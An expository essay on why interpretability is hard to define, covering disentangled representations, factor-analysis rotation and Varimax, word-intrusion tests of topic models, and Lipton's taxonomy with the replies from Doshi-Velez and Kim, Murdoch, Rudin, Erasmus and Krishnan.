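# Why interpretability is hard to define: the human side of interpretable representations

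## Background: what it takes to read a representation

A machine-learning model seldom works directly on a photograph, sentence or medical record. It first turns the input into a list of numbers, then computes its answer from that list. Researchers call the list a representation and each number in it a dimension. People who use or study these models often ask whether a representation is interpretable, meaning that a person can understand it. In the late 2010s, the computer scientists Zachary Lipton and Tim Miller argued that the answer depends partly on what that person already knows, how much they can hold in mind and what they want to find out.

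Engineers who choose a representation's dimensions by hand know what each one means. But Whitney (2016) notes in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* that a designer might tell a bicycle wheel from a car wheel by looking for spokes and circles, but would never think of the many subtler clues in a photograph. A neural network learns such clues in training and usually performs better as a result, though nobody decided beforehand what its dimensions should stand for.

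Researchers have hoped that training could produce dimensions that line up with generative factors, the properties that vary across the data and help to produce each example. In a photograph, the position of the lamp, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces are generative factors, and their effects mix in every pixel. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, proposed that a good representation should "disentangle", or separate, such factors, because different factors tend to change independently and only a few change from one moment to the next. They distinguished this goal from invariance, which makes a representation insensitive to whatever a task does not need. Invariance discards information, and it is often hard to know in advance what a later task will need, so they advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little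 information as is practical.

Informally, a representation is disentangled when each dimension of the code carries information about at most one generative factor. Bengio and colleagues left open how a computer could optimise for this, and the formal definitions and scores came later. Their account does not include a person who reads the code.

### One shape, three codes

Researchers who study disentanglement often use artificial images because they then know every generative factor exactly. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 small images, each showing one white shape. Six factors define each image: colour (always white), kind of shape (square, ellipse or heart), size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Every combination occurs exactly once.

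A simpler case shows most of the difficulties. Each image contains the same white shape on a black background, and only the shape's position varies. Its horizontal position h and vertical position v, measured from the centre, are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We consider three codes.

Code A stores (h, v). Code B stores the position along the two diagonals, ((h+v)/√2, (h−v)/√2). Code C stores v unchanged but scrambles h. It divides the horizontal line between −3 and 3 into six intervals of length 1, shuffles them, and stores the point's new position. Suppose the shuffle puts the interval from 0 to 1 between −3 and −2, and the interval from 1 to 2 between 2 and 3. If the shape slides a little to the right, from h = 0.9 to h = 1.1, while v stays at 0.5, the codes change as follows.

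| | Before the slide | After the slide |
|---|---|---|
| Code A | 0.90 and 0.50 | 1.10 and 0.50 |
| Code B | 0.99 and 0.28 | 1.13 and 0.42 |
| Code C | −2.10 and 0.50 | 2.10 and 0.50 |

All three codes keep the same information. In code B, the sum of the two numbers divided by √2 is h, and their difference divided by √2 is v. Anyone who has the list of shuffled intervals can undo code C.

With code A, nearly anyone could say after a few examples that the first number is the shape's horizontal position and the second is its vertical position. With code B, most people would need longer, because moving the shape straight to the right changes both numbers. But someone who watched the image while only the first number changed would see the shape move along a diagonal, and could describe that well. With code C, a person would soon understand v but would probably give up on the other number, because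 it jumps from one end of its range to the other when the shape has hardly moved, and no short description covers what it does.

Ranking the codes by disentanglement gives a different order. Each number in code C depends on only one generative factor, so code C is just as disentangled as code A. Code B is entangled because each of its numbers depends on both factors. A fully disentangled code can therefore be harder to read than an entangled one.

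### Properties of the code and the position of the reader

A researcher who knows the generative factors can compute a code's properties, such as which factors each dimension depends on, how much information the code keeps, and how many dimensions it has. Whether a reader can understand the code is a separate question, and nobody can answer it without specifying the reader.

Unlike most early writers, Whitney defines disentangled and interpretable representations separately. He calls a representation disentangled if it is sparse over the transformations in the data, so that flipping a light switch, for example, changes only one dimension. He calls a representation interpretable if people find it easy to understand. His test is whether a person can predict how a change in the scene would affect the code, and how a change in the code would affect the scene. Code A passes in both directions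 and code B passes with some practice, but the first number of code C fails.

He also describes two cases in which the more disentangled representation is harder to interpret. In the first, someone makes videos in which the hue of every pixel shifts from frame to frame by an amount that depends on the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object shown there. The most disentangled code would follow that rule exactly, but people would find a plain table of English object names and colour changes more interpretable. In the second, less contrived case, the best single dimension for predicting share prices might blend news opinion, consumer confidence and guesses about the central bank's next move. Three separate numbers would be easier to understand, even if the blend were the truer axis of variation.

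These are thought experiments, but they are enough to show that the two properties can differ. Whitney still expects them to go together in vision and hearing, arguing that people are good at inferring how sights and sounds arise and tend to use disentangled codes in their own minds. That is a claim about human minds, and researchers tested its consequences on people only later. The Arabic example also assumes, without saying so, that the reader knows English. A reader of Arabic might well not find the English table easier.

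### Five kinds of human factor

Interpretability depends on facts about the reader and the setting, called human factors. These are different from generative factors, which belong to the data. Five kinds of human factors come up repeatedly.

Vocabulary is the concepts and names that the reader already has. In the hue-shifting videos, for example, a viewer who knows no Arabic cannot work out the rule.

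Mental capacity is how much the reader can keep in mind at once. Whitney trained a network that encodes a picture of a face in 200 numbers, and he showed what some of them do by changing one at a time and holding the rest fixed. A person can follow one number changing, but nobody could picture the face from reading all 200 values.

Purpose is what the reader wants the code for. A doctor planning a treatment needs to reason about the factors in a diagnostic model, while a programmer looking for a fault needs to know what the system is doing at the point where it goes wrong. Purpose can even reverse which of codes A and B is easier to read. Someone who only wants to know which side of the main diagonal the shape is on can tell from the sign of code B's second number, but would have to make a comparison with code A.

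Presentation is the form in which the reader encounters the code. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) compares diagrams and sentences that hold the same information. Sentences come one after another, while a diagram arranges its contents by place and often shows directly what a reader of the sentences would have to work out, sometimes with great effort. For example, finding the two closest of thirty shapes from a table of coordinates takes tedious calculation, but a person can usually see which two they are when the same coordinates are plotted as dots.

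Prior expectation is what the reader already believes they will find. Thurstone (1934), the psychologist who did most to develop multiple factor analysis, gave an example in his address *The Vectors of Mind*. His wife had given eleven attitude scales to about 380 students. One common factor stood out, with approval of evolution, birth control, easy divorce and communism at one end, and approval of the church, prohibition and Sunday observance at the other. Thurstone called it radicalism, but admitted that there might be some question whether to call it conservatism or religion. The numbers are the same whichever name is used, so an analyst who expects to find politics will see politics in them.

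### Naming the factors in factor analysis

Thurstone's doubt about the name was a small example of a problem with his whole method. Factor analysis is used to find a few underlying factors that would account for a table of correlations, such as those between many people's scores on many tests. The result is a table of loadings, F, with a row for each test and a column for each factor, showing how much each test depends on each factor. Thurstone's fundamental theorem is that F multiplied by its transpose, FFᵀ, reproduces the correlations, apart from errors of observation.

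Many different tables of loadings fit the correlations equally well. Let Q be any rotation of the axes, so that QQᵀ is the identity. The rotated table FQ then gives (FQ)(FQ)ᵀ = FQQᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ, so the fit is unchanged. Suppose a vocabulary test has loadings of 0.8 and 0, and an arithmetic test has 0 and 0.8. An analyst would call the factors language and mathematics. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the loadings become 0.57 and 0.57 for vocabulary, and 0.57 and −0.57 for arithmetic. The analyst could name these factors too, perhaps as overall ability and a leaning towards words over numbers, but could not use the correlations to choose between the two descriptions.

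Thurstone used a ball to explain why the placing of the axes is arbitrary. Each trait is a point on the ball's surface. Traits are close together if they tend to occur in the same people and at opposite ends if they exclude each other, and these distances stay the same wherever one draws the axes through the ball. He had asked 1,300 raters to describe someone they knew by underlining words in a list of adjectives, and had found that five factors were enough to account for the 1,770 correlations between sixty of them. The data determined how many factors were needed but not which ones. At that stage, he dealt with this by looking for clusters of traits, such as friendly, congenial, broad-minded, generous and cheerful, because the traits in a cluster stay together however the axes are rotated.

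Thurstone then chose the axes by a rule he called simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints the five criteria he gave for it in 1947. Roughly, each test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, each factor should have several tests with zero loadings, and few tests should load on both factors of any pair. An analyst who plots one factor against another should then see two streaks of points along the axes, with few points between them. Thurstone computed his rotations by hand and ultimately judged them by how the diagrams looked. Where the points filled a circle evenly, he thought no choice of axes would convince anyone unless the analyst found an interpretation "that seems right".

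Simple structure is easy to defend because it helps people interpret factors. If a factor involves only a few tests, a person can look at them and ask what they have in common. In *Basic Factor Models*, Gorsuch calls the choice of this principle mathematically arbitrary and says that Thurstone used it to obtain a psychologically meaningful solution. On this view, the principle had more to do with what analysts could name than with the data.

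Rohe and Zeng disagree. They studied Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958 and which has become the most popular way to compute a rotation. Varimax computes the variance of the squared entries in each factor's column and picks the rotation that makes the sum of these variances largest. This favours columns with a few large entries and many near zero. The textbook objection to all such procedures is Anderson and Rubin's 1956 result that every rotation fits equally well if the factors are normal. Rohe and Zeng point out that this result depends on normality. By a theorem of Maxwell's, independent variables keep the same joint distribution after any rotation only if they are normal. With other distributions, the data retain some information about the original axes.

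They then prove that Varimax recovers those axes, up to their order and sign, when the factors are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is exactly 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with heavier tails. A variable that is zero more than five times in six always has a kurtosis above 3, so they read Thurstone's search for zeros as a check on the condition that makes the rotation recoverable.

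In the running example, code B is code A turned by 45 degrees, with one sign flipped. Because h and v are normal with equal spread, their joint density depends only on h² + v², and the squares of code B's two numbers add up to the same total. The two codes therefore have identical statistics, and an analyst could not determine from any amount of data which of them holds the "real" factors. Code A is the natural choice only because people talk about left, right, up and down.

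Varimax would have found code A if the positions had followed a distribution with clearly heavier tails. *Discussion of "Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference"* (2022) gives a sample size sufficient for recovery, which grows without limit as the kurtosis falls towards 3. Below 3, Varimax can fail altogether. The positions in dSprites are evenly spread, with a kurtosis of about 1.8. The diagonals have a kurtosis of about 2.4 and score higher on the Varimax criterion, so Varimax would return code B for those two positions.

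Rohe and Zeng's result therefore shows that rotation is not always arbitrary, but it requires independent factors. That condition may not hold in the study of mental abilities, where factor analysis began, since Thurstone himself believed that all mental abilities correlate positively. Even when the data single out an axis, a person may not be able to name it. The two numbers of code C are as independent of each other as those of code A, yet one of them is still a jumble. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023), which builds on the theorem, still mentions a long-standing controversy over what a Varimax rotation means.

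### Spotting the intruder

For most of this history, the evidence that people could read the factors was the analysts' own word. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) measured how well people could read the topics in topic models, which do for text roughly what factor analysis does for test scores. A topic model infers a set of topics from a collection of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and the model describes each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually judged such models by held-out likelihood, the probability that the model gives to documents it has not seen, and then printed a few topics as word lists to show that they made sense.

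The first test, word intrusion, measured whether a topic's words seem coherent to people. The experimenters took the five most probable words of a topic and added one that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. A participant saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. Given dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, nearly everyone picks apple. If the topic has no theme that people recognise, participants can only guess. The score, called model precision, is the share of participants who found the added word.

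In the second test, topic intrusion, participants read a document's title and first few sentences along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three were the topics the model weighted most heavily for that document, and the fourth was an intruder picked at random from the low-weight topics. Participants had to find the intruder. The score compares the weight the model gave the true intruder with the weight it gave the participant's choice. It is zero when the participant picks the intruder and falls further below zero when they pick a topic the model weighted more heavily.

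Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The oldest was pLSI, short for probabilistic latent semantic indexing. LDA, or latent Dirichlet allocation, came next, and the newest was CTM, the correlated topic model. The three differ in their assumptions about how topics combine within a document. The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Eight workers completed each ten-question job, for 7 to 15 cents a job.

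The statistical ranking of the models did not match the human ranking. CTM generally predicted unseen text best, but its topics did worst with the workers. LDA did best on word intrusion in most conditions. Across the fitted models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower precision, and the experimenters suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become finer-grained. One 50-topic LDA model produced a topic with the leading words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight workers picked taxis as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic. They had no such trouble with a topic headed by artist, exhibition, gallery, museum and painting.

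There is good evidence that statistical fit does not guarantee readable topics, but weaker evidence that better fit makes topics worse. CTM's statistical lead was less uniform than the summary suggests. It ranked the words of unseen documents best in five of the six combinations of collection and topic number, but had the best likelihood in only three. The trend lines for each kind of model run through just three points per collection, one for each number of topics. The experimenters also note that CTM looks for topics that go together, so the planted word may come from a closely related topic, which makes it hard to spot even if the original topic is perfectly clear. On topic intrusion, the scores of LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics, and only CTM showed the negative relation with fit.

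Several of the human factors affected the design. In early trials the workers needed too much encyclopedic knowledge, so the experimenters adjusted for vocabulary by removing all proper nouns from the texts. The workers saw five or eight words of a topic that covers a vocabulary of more than 8,000, so they were judging that presentation as much as the topic. Words with many dictionary senses made the task somewhat harder. Each score also combines the answers of eight anonymous people, so a precision of one half could mean that everybody found the topic vague, or that it was obvious to four workers who knew the subject and unclear to the other four.

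## Lipton's argument that interpretability is several ideas, and the replies (2016–2022)

Word intrusion gave researchers a way to measure whether people could make sense of a topic, but seven years later many were still calling their models interpretable without measuring anything or defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, surveyed the literature and concluded that "interpretable" was an ill-defined term, rather than a word whose agreed meaning nobody had managed to write down. He complained that machine-learning conferences kept publishing papers that used the term in a "quasi-mathematical way". In his view it covers several distinct ideas, which people want for different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

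Lipton mainly considers supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict answers from examples labeled with the correct answer. He hardly discusses learned representations as such, but his distinctions still matter for them because only some kinds of understanding require a person to read the representation.

### Five reasons to ask for an interpretation

Developers usually score a supervised model solely by comparing its predictions with the right answers on examples kept out of training. Lipton infers that anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. For example, an employer who automates hiring wants decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but ethics and legality are very hard to express as quantities a computer can maximise. Lipton finds five such aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and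 fair and ethical decisions.

Trust is the vaguest of these. If it means confidence that the model will predict well, a good enough record of accuracy should justify it without any interpretation. It might instead mean feeling more at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding has no further use. Or it might mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. People lose nothing by handing over control to a model that errs only where they would too, but they have a reason to keep supervising one that fails on cases they find easy.

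Researchers who want causality hope that a model fitted to find associations will suggest causes they can then test. But an unobserved factor may cause both of the associated variables. Transferability means the model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Their risk was lower in the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

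Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision. A doctor may get more from seeing similar past cases than from a bare diagnosis. Fairness matters to the people those decisions affect. Courts use models to predict who will reoffend, and an accuracy score gives little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race. European regulations, new at the time, proposed a right to an explanation and a right to contest automated decisions. Lipton argues that a useful explanation would therefore have to make claims that could turn out false, and offer a way to change the decision if they did.

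Different people have these aims. A scientist looking for causes needs patterns that hold across the whole dataset, while a defendant needs to know which facts about her raised her score and whether they are correct. One explanation is unlikely to serve both, so the reader's purpose matters even before anyone looks inside a model.

### Transparency of the whole, the parts and the training

Lipton divides the ways of meeting these demands into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the model works, and he distinguishes three kinds, in which a person understands the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it. Post-hoc explanation means getting information about a trained model's output, which need not show how the model works.

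A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within "several orders of magnitude". Even three orders of magnitude is the difference between one minute and nearly 17 hours. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* also does not specify who performs the calculations. In a follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton notes that some researchers equate interpretability with simplicity, and so with how little mental effort a model demands of the person interpreting it. On that view, the definition of interpretability depends partly on that person's mental capacity.

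A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might hold all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Whether an explanation is intuitive depends on who reads it, since a nurse would know that 150 is alarming but many patients would not. The inputs must also be understandable, so a model that uses anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple.

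Even a readable part of a model can mislead. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Reading that weight as the effect of the vaccine is therefore intuitive but may be wrong.

Of Lipton's notions, decomposability bears most directly on representations. Suppose a simple linear model predicts from code C, which stores a shape's vertical position unchanged but shuffles its horizontal position. The weight on the shuffled number has an exact mathematical meaning, but nobody could explain intuitively what it does. The same kind of model is easy to explain if it works from code A, which stores both positions unchanged. Many neural networks end in a similar, nearly linear step, applied to a representation computed by the earlier layers. A person can understand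 that step only if they can understand the dimensions that go into it. Lipton does not pursue this point. He mostly treats learned representations as things to visualize or as a way to find similar examples.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. This kind of transparency is for people who can follow the proof, which doesn't explain an individual patient's prediction. Lipton adds that humans are not transparent in any of the three senses.

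### How the ranking changes with the notion

An invented example shows how much a model's interpretability depends on the notion chosen. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a cancer will return, and it has three models. The first is a linear model that multiplies the activity of each of 10,000 genes by a weight and adds up the results with a constant. The second is a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about the same genes, such as whether a gene's activity is above 3.2. Each prediction takes 15 questions in a row, and the next question always depends on the last answer, so the full tree contains 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 questions. The third is a small neural network that uses only five familiar measurements, such as age and tumour size. These feed into four hidden units, which feed into one output, for a total of 24 weights and 5 constants.

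A person with a pencil needs five seconds for each step or each item they read. For one prediction, the linear model requires 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 additions, and the tree requires 15 comparisons. The network requires 24 multiplications, 24 additions and 4 checks for negative numbers, which its hidden units replace with zero.

| | Linear model | Decision tree | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
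| One prediction by hand | about 28 hours | 75 seconds | 4 minutes 20 seconds |
| Reading the whole model | about 14 hours | about 46 hours | 2 minutes 25 seconds |
| Parts with an intuitive explanation | every weight, for someone who knows the genes | every question, for someone who knows the genes | the inputs and the output, but probably not the hidden units |
| What is known about training | one solution, given a suitable penalty on large weights | usually repeatable, but perhaps not the best tree | the result can depend on the random starting point |

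The tree's prediction for one patient is the easiest to follow, although the tree is the hardest model to take in as a whole. Lipton anticipates this difference when he suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The network ranks best on total size but worst on decomposability, at least for a geneticist. The patient might reverse the decomposability ranking, since she knows what age and tumour size are but has never heard of most of the genes. The linear model does badly on both measures of time but has the strongest guarantee about training.

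Whether a person can simulate a model also depends on what counts as a "reasonable" time. In ten minutes, a person can simulate the tree and the network for one prediction, but in one minute they can simulate none of the three models. Someone who works ten times as fast would still need nearly three hours for the linear model.

This is the basis for Lipton's best-known conclusion, that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they stop being simulatable when they have too many inputs and decomposable when those inputs are heavily engineered. Designers often need engineered inputs to make a linear model perform as well as a network that works on raw data, so they may have to give up decomposability to keep algorithmic transparency.

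### Explanations after the fact

Lipton discusses four kinds of post-hoc explanation, the first of which is text. In one line of work, researchers trained one model to choose actions and a second model to describe the first one's strategy in words. The second model learned by imitating human players' explanations, so it could produce a plausible sentence even if that sentence did not describe what the first model was doing.

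The second kind is visualisation. A technique called t-SNE draws a high-dimensional representation as a flat map, usually with similar examples close together. Researchers have also altered a picture step by step to make chosen units in an image classifier respond more strongly. Dog faces spread across the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals.

Local explanations cover only one case at a time. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Finally, explanation by example shows which other cases the model represents most similarly. Doctors do something comparable when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

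Lipton also counts showing people a topic's most probable words as a post-hoc explanation, and cites Chang and colleagues as a reason to be careful with it. In the later journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he adds that researchers discuss the form of such explanations but have no rigorous standard for whether one is correct. Some researchers avoid the problem by asking people which explanation they prefer. The answers are useful for learning about readers, but people can prefer a false explanation.

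He compares this with college admissions. Journalists and social scientists have reported that colleges attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, which often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A developer who adjusts explanations until users are satisfied could end up with similarly misleading explanations without intending to deceive anyone.

Lipton accepts post-hoc explanation as a form of interpretability. He argues that it is the only form that applies to people, and that it lets developers keep an accurate model that nobody can follow in detail. He also warns against giving up accuracy for transparency merely because an institution is biased against new methods. A transparent model might win doctors' trust in the short term but help patients less than a better opaque one.

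Lipton asks that every claim about interpretability fix a definition. Someone who claims a form of transparency can show it directly, but someone who offers a post-hoc explanation should say what it is for and give evidence that it serves that purpose. This is good advice, but it leaves a lot out. Lipton lists aims and properties but says little about which property serves which aim, and he does not say how to collect the evidence or from whom.

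### Experiments, audiences and domains

Three groups of researchers later supplied parts of what was missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, do not cite Lipton, but they come closest to meeting his demand for evidence. They call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it "in understandable terms to a human", and spend most of the paper on how to test this.

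Like Lipton, they think people need interpretations when a formal goal leaves something out, which they call incompleteness. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An engineer can calculate how uncertain a missile's position is, but not the effect of a danger that nobody thought to include. A system that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because mistakes matter little or because long experience has shown that it works.

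Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. Experimenters should also compare the explanation with one written by another person. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, so experimenters can use more participants with less training. The participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. They count word intrusion among the prediction tasks. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A computer calculates a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model, and the researcher assumes that a better value means the model is easier to understand.

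The three codes for the position of a shape show why the levels matter. Any proxy that rewards disentanglement alone would give codes A and C the same score. A human-grounded test in which people predict how code C will change when the shape moves would soon separate them. An application-grounded test might give a different result, because a person who needed only the vertical position could use either code. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a proxy is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. Without such experiments, it is only a hypothesis that people can read a code with a high disentanglement score.

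They also list factors about readers that experimenters could vary, including time and expertise. A reader may have seconds at a bedside or days in a laboratory. A specialist groups details into larger units, which they call cognitive chunks, and may prefer a larger model that confirms what she knows to a smaller, more opaque one. An ethicist in the same hospital may want something else. The definition's "a human" therefore covers many different people, and an experiment supports a claim only about people and tasks like the ones it included. They offer these factors as hypotheses. Finding out which ones matter would take an experiment for every cell in a large table of methods and real tasks, which they acknowledge would be expensive.

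Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, cite Lipton but specify the reader, which he had not done. For a model to be simulatable, the person "for whom the interpretation is intended" must be able to reason through it. They judge an interpretation by its predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the data), its descriptive accuracy (how faithfully the interpretation captures what the model has learned) and its relevancy (whether it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem). In genomics, they note, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, although the four interpretations should be consistent.

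Their examples show that a person can learn something important from a model without being able to simulate it. One model predicts the risk of stroke from a list of only seven if-then statements, learned from 12,586 patients, and most people could follow all of it. The pneumonia model that Lipton mentions is much larger. It uses 46 features of 14,199 patients, and it adds up a curve for each feature and a heat map for each pair of features it includes. Nobody could keep all of that in mind, but the researchers could look at the asthma term by itself, see that its effect was in the wrong direction, and correct it before any hospital relied on the model. Murdoch and colleagues call a model modular when people can interpret meaningful portions of it independently.

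Murdoch and colleagues also discuss a learned representation that they describe as interpretable "to biologists". Researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to break down images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos into 21 basic patterns, which resemble the regions where organs later form. Murdoch and colleagues do not say how anyone tested whether the patterns are interpretable, but naming the audience makes the claim much easier to check, because a sceptic would know to ask biologists.

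Murdoch and colleagues admit that descriptive accuracy and relevancy are both hard to measure, and that researchers often fall back on a few hand-picked examples that look reasonable. They think the best evidence of relevancy is that someone used the interpretation to solve a real problem. They consider studies with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers second best, because these workers are a general audience who may know nothing about the subject. The same limitation applies to the word-intrusion results.

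Their definition of interpretable machine learning also shifts the goal slightly, to using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. Biologists could gain much of that knowledge from the 21 patterns without knowing how the factorisation works. Lipton would call this informativeness and distinguish it from transparency.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds simple models for decisions with serious consequences, doubts that a general definition exists, and argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that interpretability is specific to each domain. For tables of meaningful variables, she often favours models with few parts, because people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. One of her example models predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to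 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of the entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. Judging from the documentation, Rudin also thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published the formula. Publication could make it readable without changing the model, so access is one of the facts about the setting that interpretability depends on.

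Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn the domain-specific view into a recipe. The designer looks for the model f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f),

subject to any further constraints on the model's form. The first term is the average error over the n examples zᵢ, and C sets how much error the designer will accept for a lower penalty. In a table of medical records, the penalty might count the rules. For photographs that would make little sense, because nobody would find an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels. The designer might require disentanglement instead. Rudin and colleagues compare this with measures of accuracy, where researchers choose whichever suits the problem and do not expect one measure to serve everywhere.

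This satisfies Lipton's demand that each claim fix a definition. But the reader is involved only while the designer and the domain experts choose the penalty. The computer then minimises it without anyone reading the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim's experiments would be the way to test whether a lower penalty helps people understand the model. A single domain can also include different kinds of reader. The geneticist and the patient in the cancer example both belong to medicine, but they could not read the same model.

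Rudin is more critical of post-hoc explanations than Lipton. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she argues, people could use the explanation and discard the model. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions can mislead. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce its predictions using race and so attribute them to something the first model never used.

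Rudin also disputes that transparency generally reduces accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more. Rudin reports that she has yet to find a high-stakes decision that needs a black box. Her evidence is strong for tables whose columns already mean something. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have the advantage with images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is of little use by itself. They maintain that interpretable networks can be just as accurate on such data, but someone first has to make sense of a learned representation.

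### Explanation without a reader, and goals without interpretability

In two replies, philosophers ask a different question from Lipton's. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) think much of the confusion comes from treating explanation, understanding and interpretation as the same thing. Miller, for example, uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher start with theories of explanation that philosophers of science had developed long before, and ask whether these apply to neural networks.

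Erasmus and colleagues use four theories of explanation. In the oldest, someone explains an event by deducing it from a law and some facts. For example, a steel ball rolled across the table because magnets attract iron and steel, and someone had brought a magnet near it. They apply this theory to a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. The classification follows by arithmetic from the weights, the pixel values and the rule that the most probable class wins. In the second theory, an explanation shows that statistical laws made the event probable. Facts about the training procedure and the data can explain the network's accuracy in this way. A person can also explain the network's output using the remaining two theories, by tracing causes and their interactions or by describing the parts of a mechanism and what each part does.

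None of these theories requires the explanation to be short, and a deduction can have a million steps. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that making a network more complex makes the explanation harder to understand but does not make the network less explainable. Understanding depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist cannot.

They define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a second, more understandable one. The second explanation may cover fewer cases, such as the classification of just one patient. It may be an approximation, such as a small decision tree that gives similar answers to the network it replaces. Or it may correspond exactly to the original but use more familiar terms. In one of their examples, the explanation of a classification contains a variable v, and the interpreter finds out what v stands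 for and replaces it throughout with "radiologically white tissue".

Analysts also do this when they name a factor or a dimension. Code C fits the scheme well. Listing every calculation in a model that uses it would explain the model completely, but almost nobody would understand the explanation. A person who had the list of shuffled intervals could rewrite the explanation in terms of left and right without losing any information.

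Some philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience, and that a list of weights that helps nobody understand is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they do not understand, and often do so while learning. The dispute makes little difference to a person trying to read a representation, because the reader's limits matter whether philosophers count them as limits on explanation or on understanding.

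Their account brings together the post-hoc methods that Lipton had listed separately, since each could count as an attempt to make some explanation more understandable. But the difficulty is now in saying what "more understandable" means, and they say that a full account of understanding is beyond the scope of their paper. They define interpretability as the ability to provide an interpretation. Read literally, this would make almost any model interpretable, because somebody could nearly always make the full list of calculations a little clearer to someone. To compare two representations, a researcher would still have to specify the reader and measure how much that reader understood.

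The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether anyone needs the concept of interpretability. According to Andrea Pederferri's summary of her paper "Against Interpretability" in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan argues that terms such as "interpretability" and "explainability" are neither intuitively clear nor easy to put into technical practice. She says people mostly want these properties as a means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy, and advises them to pursue those goals directly, by whatever methods work. Erasmus and colleagues report that she also thinks the search for definitions leads people to treat every problem with an opaque model as a reason to seek more transparency.

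Lipton's argument partly supports Krishnan. If people ask for interpretations because they cannot write down what they want, they should need fewer as they learn to write it down. Doshi-Velez and Kim report that this happened with fairness and privacy, where researchers formalised some of the criteria and made rapid progress without interpretability. Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's claim about other solutions compelling, but do not think it justifies leaving the term undefined while so many people keep using it.

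A better answer is that people cannot directly address a problem they have not thought of. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that bias and fairness metrics always measure known attributes. To measure gender bias, a researcher needs to have thought of gender and to have data on it. In the pneumonia case, a test for errors about asthma would have exposed the fault, but only someone who already suspected asthma would have written one. The researchers found the fault because they could read the model.

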